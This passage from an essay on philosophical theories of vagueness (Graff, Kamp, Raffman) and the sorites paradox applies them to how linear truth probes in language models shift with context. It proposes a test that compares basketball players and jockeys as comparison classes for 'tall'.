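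She explains this with a rule she calls the similarity constraint. If two things are very similar in the relevant respect, and their similarity is salient (roughly, we are attending to it), a vague word applies to both or to neither. Suppose someone asks whether two men, both around 5 feet 11 inches, are tall. We have some freedom to answer yes or no. But if one is only just noticeably shorter than the other, we can't say that one is tall and the other isn't.

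The boundary can fall between two very similar things when nobody is attending to their similarity. Graff imagines an art collector who keeps purely red paintings in one room and purely orange ones in another. Someone gives her a painted spectrum running from red to orange. If she cuts it in half without thinking and hangs each half in the matching room, she can truthfully say that each room still contains only its own colour. If she agonises over where to cut, the colours on either side of every possible cut will look too alike to separate.

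The same thing happens when we examine a sorites premise, so in Graff's words, "the boundary can never be where we are looking". Considering a man of 1,800 mm and a man of 1,799 mm together makes their similarity salient, which makes it true that if the first is tall, so is the second. The exception must be elsewhere in the series, and if we look there, it moves again.

She derives the constraint from her view that "tall" means "having significantly more height than is typical". Whether a difference is significant depends on our interests. If a few grains fall off the scoop while we are making coffee, counting and replacing them would take more effort than it is worth, so the amounts with and without those grains are the same for present purposes. Similarly, when we are actively considering two nearly equal heights, they are the same for present purposes, so one can't be significantly above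 the norm while the other isn't.

Hans Kamp's earlier theory, from 1981, relies on previous verdicts rather than attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamp treats a context as the set of sentences we have already accepted. Once we accept that a man of 1,800 mm is tall, that sentence is part of the context in which we judge the man of 1,799 mm, so he is tall too. Every individual premise is therefore true. The general premise is still false, because if we added it to the context, the same man would count as both tall and not tall. A false generalisation whose instances are all true is even stranger than the supervaluationist's false generalisation, which has no false instances.

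The collector's painting is a problem for Kamp's rule. Suppose she is showing a guest the orange half, and they agree that even its reddest edge is orange. By Kamp's rule, the nearly identical edge in the other room must then be orange too, so her red room doesn't contain only red. Graff's rule seems to have an advantage here. It doesn't have this consequence, because neither the collector nor her guest is thinking about the other half.

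Diana Raffman's 1994 theory concerns a speaker who judges a series of men, each slightly shorter than the last, and must at some point stop calling them tall. Raffman suggests that when the speaker first says "not tall", the speaker also becomes disposed to say it of several men called tall a moment earlier. Because of this "backward spread", the speaker never puts neighbouring men in different categories within a single context.

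### Holding the context fixed

The obvious objection is that vagueness survives when the context is fixed. Even if we specify the population, the purpose and the moment, and list every height, "tall" will still have borderline cases and the sorites argument will still look convincing. Graff agrees that naming a comparison class doesn't remove the vagueness.

She answers that we can't examine the premises without changing which similarities are salient. At any one moment there is a boundary, but it lies between two heights that we aren't considering together. A further objection is that if every neighbouring pair were salient at once, the similarity constraint would link the whole series, and Graff would be tall if Michael Jordan is. She replies that there are too many pairs for us to attend to each similarity. A fallback is that "tall" would then express no property at all, since no standard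 could satisfy all the constraints on its use.

Graff also says it is a brute fact that some height is the least one significantly greater than is typical. This is consistent, but she still faces a version of the epistemicists' question of what could make that height the least one, because a moving boundary also needs something to fix its position at each moment.

Åkerman and Greenough (2010) reply in *Hold the context fixed, vagueness still remains* that the objection loses its force against two forms of contextualism. Bones and Raffman (2019), in *Contextualism and the Sorites Paradox*, call it misleading to read contextualists as claiming that vagueness just is context-sensitivity. The objection seems to succeed against anyone who makes that claim, but it is much weaker against someone who uses context only to explain why the sorites premises are tempting.

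In her later theory, from 2014, Raffman conceded that context-sensitivity is common among vague words but isn't what makes them vague. She now holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within a single context. A competent speaker going down a series of ages for ballerinas, for example, may stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5. Each of these ways of using the word gives every claim an ordinary truth value and makes the sorites premise false.

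Jason Stanley raises a different objection, using sentences that contain the vague word only once: "If that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is too", and so on. Words such as "now" can't change their reference in this construction. "Jack is tired now and Jill is too" means they are tired at the same time. If "heap" works like "now", its standard can't shift along the series, yet the argument is just as tempting. Raffman denies that vague words work like "now", citing "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard for "big" plainly changes. Her example shows that such shifts are possible, although the change from elephants to fleas is much more obvious than the change from one heap to the next.

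Contextualism is therefore a fourth position about where the boundary is, but it can be combined with the other three accounts of what a borderline claim is. Graff believes every claim is true or false, but she points out that a supervaluationist could also accept her similarity constraint by admitting only precisifications that keep saliently similar things together. Scott Soames combines shifting standards with truth-value gaps and the strong Kleene tables. So if a truth probe showed that the boundary of "tall" moves, we would still need other tests to find out whether the model represents borderline claims as gaps.

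### Switching early between colours

If earlier verdicts affect later ones, people should judge the same case differently depending on which end of a series they start from. Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley tested this in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013). They showed people shades that changed step by step between blue and green in one series, and between yellow and orange in another. They were looking for persistence, where people keep using the first colour word for longer than they otherwise would.

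They found the reverse. As an illustration, suppose that fifteen squares run from blue to green, and that someone who sees them in random order switches at the eighth:

| Starting colour | Switch if the first category persists | Switch if people leave it early |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (counting up from square 1) | Square 10 | Square 6 |
| Green (counting down from square 15) | Square 6 | Square 10 |

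The participants' answers followed the pattern in the last column both when they chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no to a single name. Their answers did not follow it when they matched squares to colour samples without using names. The effect therefore seems to come from applying the words and not just from how the colours look after a run of similar ones.

Égré and colleagues explain the early switch using the strict and tolerant standards of Cobreros and colleagues. Squares in the middle are both blue and green by the tolerant standard, and neither by the strict one. Someone who starts at the blue end could stop calling the squares blue once the word no longer applies strictly, although it would still apply tolerantly for several more squares.

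Raffman, by contrast, reported persistence. The two results needn't conflict if they concern different moments. Backward spread happens after a switch, so a speaker who has just moved to "green" and then turns back should keep saying "green" for squares she had called blue. She could do that even if she made the first switch early.

The early switch is some evidence against Kamp's rule as a description of behaviour, since accepting that one square is blue should make people more willing to accept that the next one is. It doesn't refute contextualism, because the boundary still depended on the order of presentation. Researchers using a truth probe should therefore give the model each height in a fresh context. If they put the whole series into one conversation, they should run it in both directions.

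### Truth directions under a changing context

A probe's score for a sentence depends on what comes before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* using pairs of sentences, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet". They tested four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and compared relevant premises with unrelated ones and with strings of random characters.

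These are the results for logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b, using grade-school science questions. The last two columns give the typical size of the change from irrelevant text, as a multiple of the change from the relevant premises:

| Probe trained on | Score when premises support the claim | Score without premises | Score when premises contradict it | Effect of unrelated premises | Effect of random characters |
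|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Claims with premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Relevant premises moved both probes' scores in the right direction. But for the probe trained on claims alone, irrelevant text typically moved the score about as far. Training with premises halved the relative effect of random characters and reduced that of unrelated premises by about a third. Most truth probes are trained on isolated statements, so if a new sentence changes the score for "A man of 185 cm is tall", the change could easily have nothing to do with the standard for "tall".

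Schouten and colleagues also ran a causal test on Llama2-13b. Without changing the text, they moved the model's activations for a premise along the truth direction, from true towards false. Scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for claims that the premise supported and rose for claims that it contradicted. The model therefore seems to use the direction when it carries information from one sentence to the next, though the modest effect suggests that it uses other information too.

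Context can also change the direction itself. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) asked four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true one to get what they call a truth vector. They then measured how much the passage rotated the vector and changed its length.

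The angle between the vectors with and without context was nearly 90 degrees in the early layers, narrowed in the middle layers, and then either stayed about the same or widened again. Context usually made the vectors longer, which moved true and false answers further apart. In the two larger models, relevant passages differed from random text mostly by rotating the vector more, and in the two smaller ones by lengthening it. One exception was some legal texts, for which random characters rotated the Llama model's vector about ten degrees more than the relevant passage did.

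Rotation matters because a probe's direction is fixed after training. If the probe points along the original truth vector and context rotates that vector by an angle θ, the separation that the probe detects is:

new separation = old separation × change in length × cos θ

If the vector rotates by 60 degrees and becomes 1.2 times as long, the separation along the probe's direction is 1.2 × 0.5, or 60% of the original. True and false claims would both move towards the middle of the scale, so clear cases could look borderline. At 90 degrees the probe would no longer separate true claims from false ones, and beyond that it would rank false claims above true ones.

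A probe's scores can reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on factual yes/no questions and applied it to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They then replayed conversations in which a model claimed to be conscious or preached about chakras. The scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, wrong answers came to score as more factual than right ones. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the scores flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories presented openly as science fiction changed the scores much less.

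The facts about chakras don't change during a conversation, so these reversals aren't shifts in where a vague word applies. Lampinen and colleagues think they reflect the role that the model is playing. None of the three studies varied a comparison class for a vague predicate. (One of the datasets that Adarsh and colleagues used is called "Borderlines", but it contains geographic fact-checks.)

### Basketball players and jockeys

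A comparison-class test could use the sentence "A man of 185 cm is tall" after either of these:

- The next sentence is about professional basketball players.
- The next sentence is about professional jockeys.

Each introduction names a kind of person because, as Graff argues, a comparison class needs a typical height, not just a set of members. If an accident killed all the tallest basketball players, the tallest survivor would not automatically become tall for a basketball player. Calling a computer "tall for a thing on my desk" also sounds odd, since things on a desk have no typical height.

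Suppose the middle of the borderline region is 200 cm for basketball players, 180 cm for men in general and 165 cm for jockeys. If the three toy models shift accordingly but otherwise stay the same, they give these values for the man of 185 cm:

| Toy model | After basketball players | No introduction | After jockeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary model: score | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Degree model: score | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
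| Gap model: score | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Gap model: off-axis signal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

All the theories predict the same movement, because in all of them "tall" can mean "tall for a basketball player". The new midpoint, where a man should score 0.5, is 200 cm after the sentence about basketball players and 165 cm after the one about jockeys. Only the gap model predicts that the borderline signal will move to those heights; the other two predict no such signal there. An off-axis signal that stayed at 180 cm whatever the introduction would be a signal for that height, not for borderline cases of "tall".

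The test can distinguish a probe that follows the comparison class from one that detects word association or plausible text. Writers use "tall" more often near "basketball" than near "jockey", so a probe that detects association or plausibility should give a higher score after the sentence about basketball players, while one that follows the comparison class should give a lower score.

Researchers would also need to rule out general effects of context. The score for "A man of 185 cm is taller than 180 cm" should be the same after either introduction, and an introduction about accountants should barely change the score for "tall". Lampinen and colleagues found that general facts can keep their scores while the scores of claims about the conversation's topic reverse, so checking that the probe still works on statements about cities wouldn't be enough. If the model doesn't apply the introduction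 to the man, researchers could use the explicit statement "A man of 185 cm is tall for a basketball player" to test whether it can use the comparison class at all.

### Considering two neighbours together

Every theory accepts that the boundary moves with the comparison class, so testing this doesn't distinguish between them. Contextualism differs in its claims about neighbouring cases, so a further test could use men of 181 and 180 cm. Without an introduction, their scores in the boundary model are 0.58 and 0.50, and the difference of 0.08 is the probability that the cut-off falls between the two men.

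If Graff is right, pointing out how similar the two men are should rule out a boundary between them, and both men would then score 0.50 / (1 − 0.08), or about 0.54. Kamp's rule applies only once a verdict has been accepted, so pointing out the similarity should change nothing. But after the model accepts that the man of 181 cm is tall, the claim about the man of 180 cm should score 1. If the boundary is fixed but unknown, accepting that verdict rules out only cut-offs above 181 cm, and the score should rise to 0.50 / 0.58, or about 0.86.

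| Text before the two claims | Fixed, unknown boundary | Kamp's rule | Graff's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 and 0.50 | 0.58 and 0.50 | 0.58 and 0.50 |
| The two men are almost the same height | 0.58 and 0.50 | 0.58 and 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.54 |
| The same, and the man of 181 cm is tall | 1 and 0.86 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The early switching in the colour experiments suggests another possible result, in which accepting the first verdict makes the second score fall below 0.50.

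A rise to 1 could also mean that the model is repeating its last verdict. Researchers could check for this with an exact claim. After reading that a man of 181 cm is taller than 180.5 cm, the model should still represent the claim that a man of 180 cm is taller than 180.5 cm as false.
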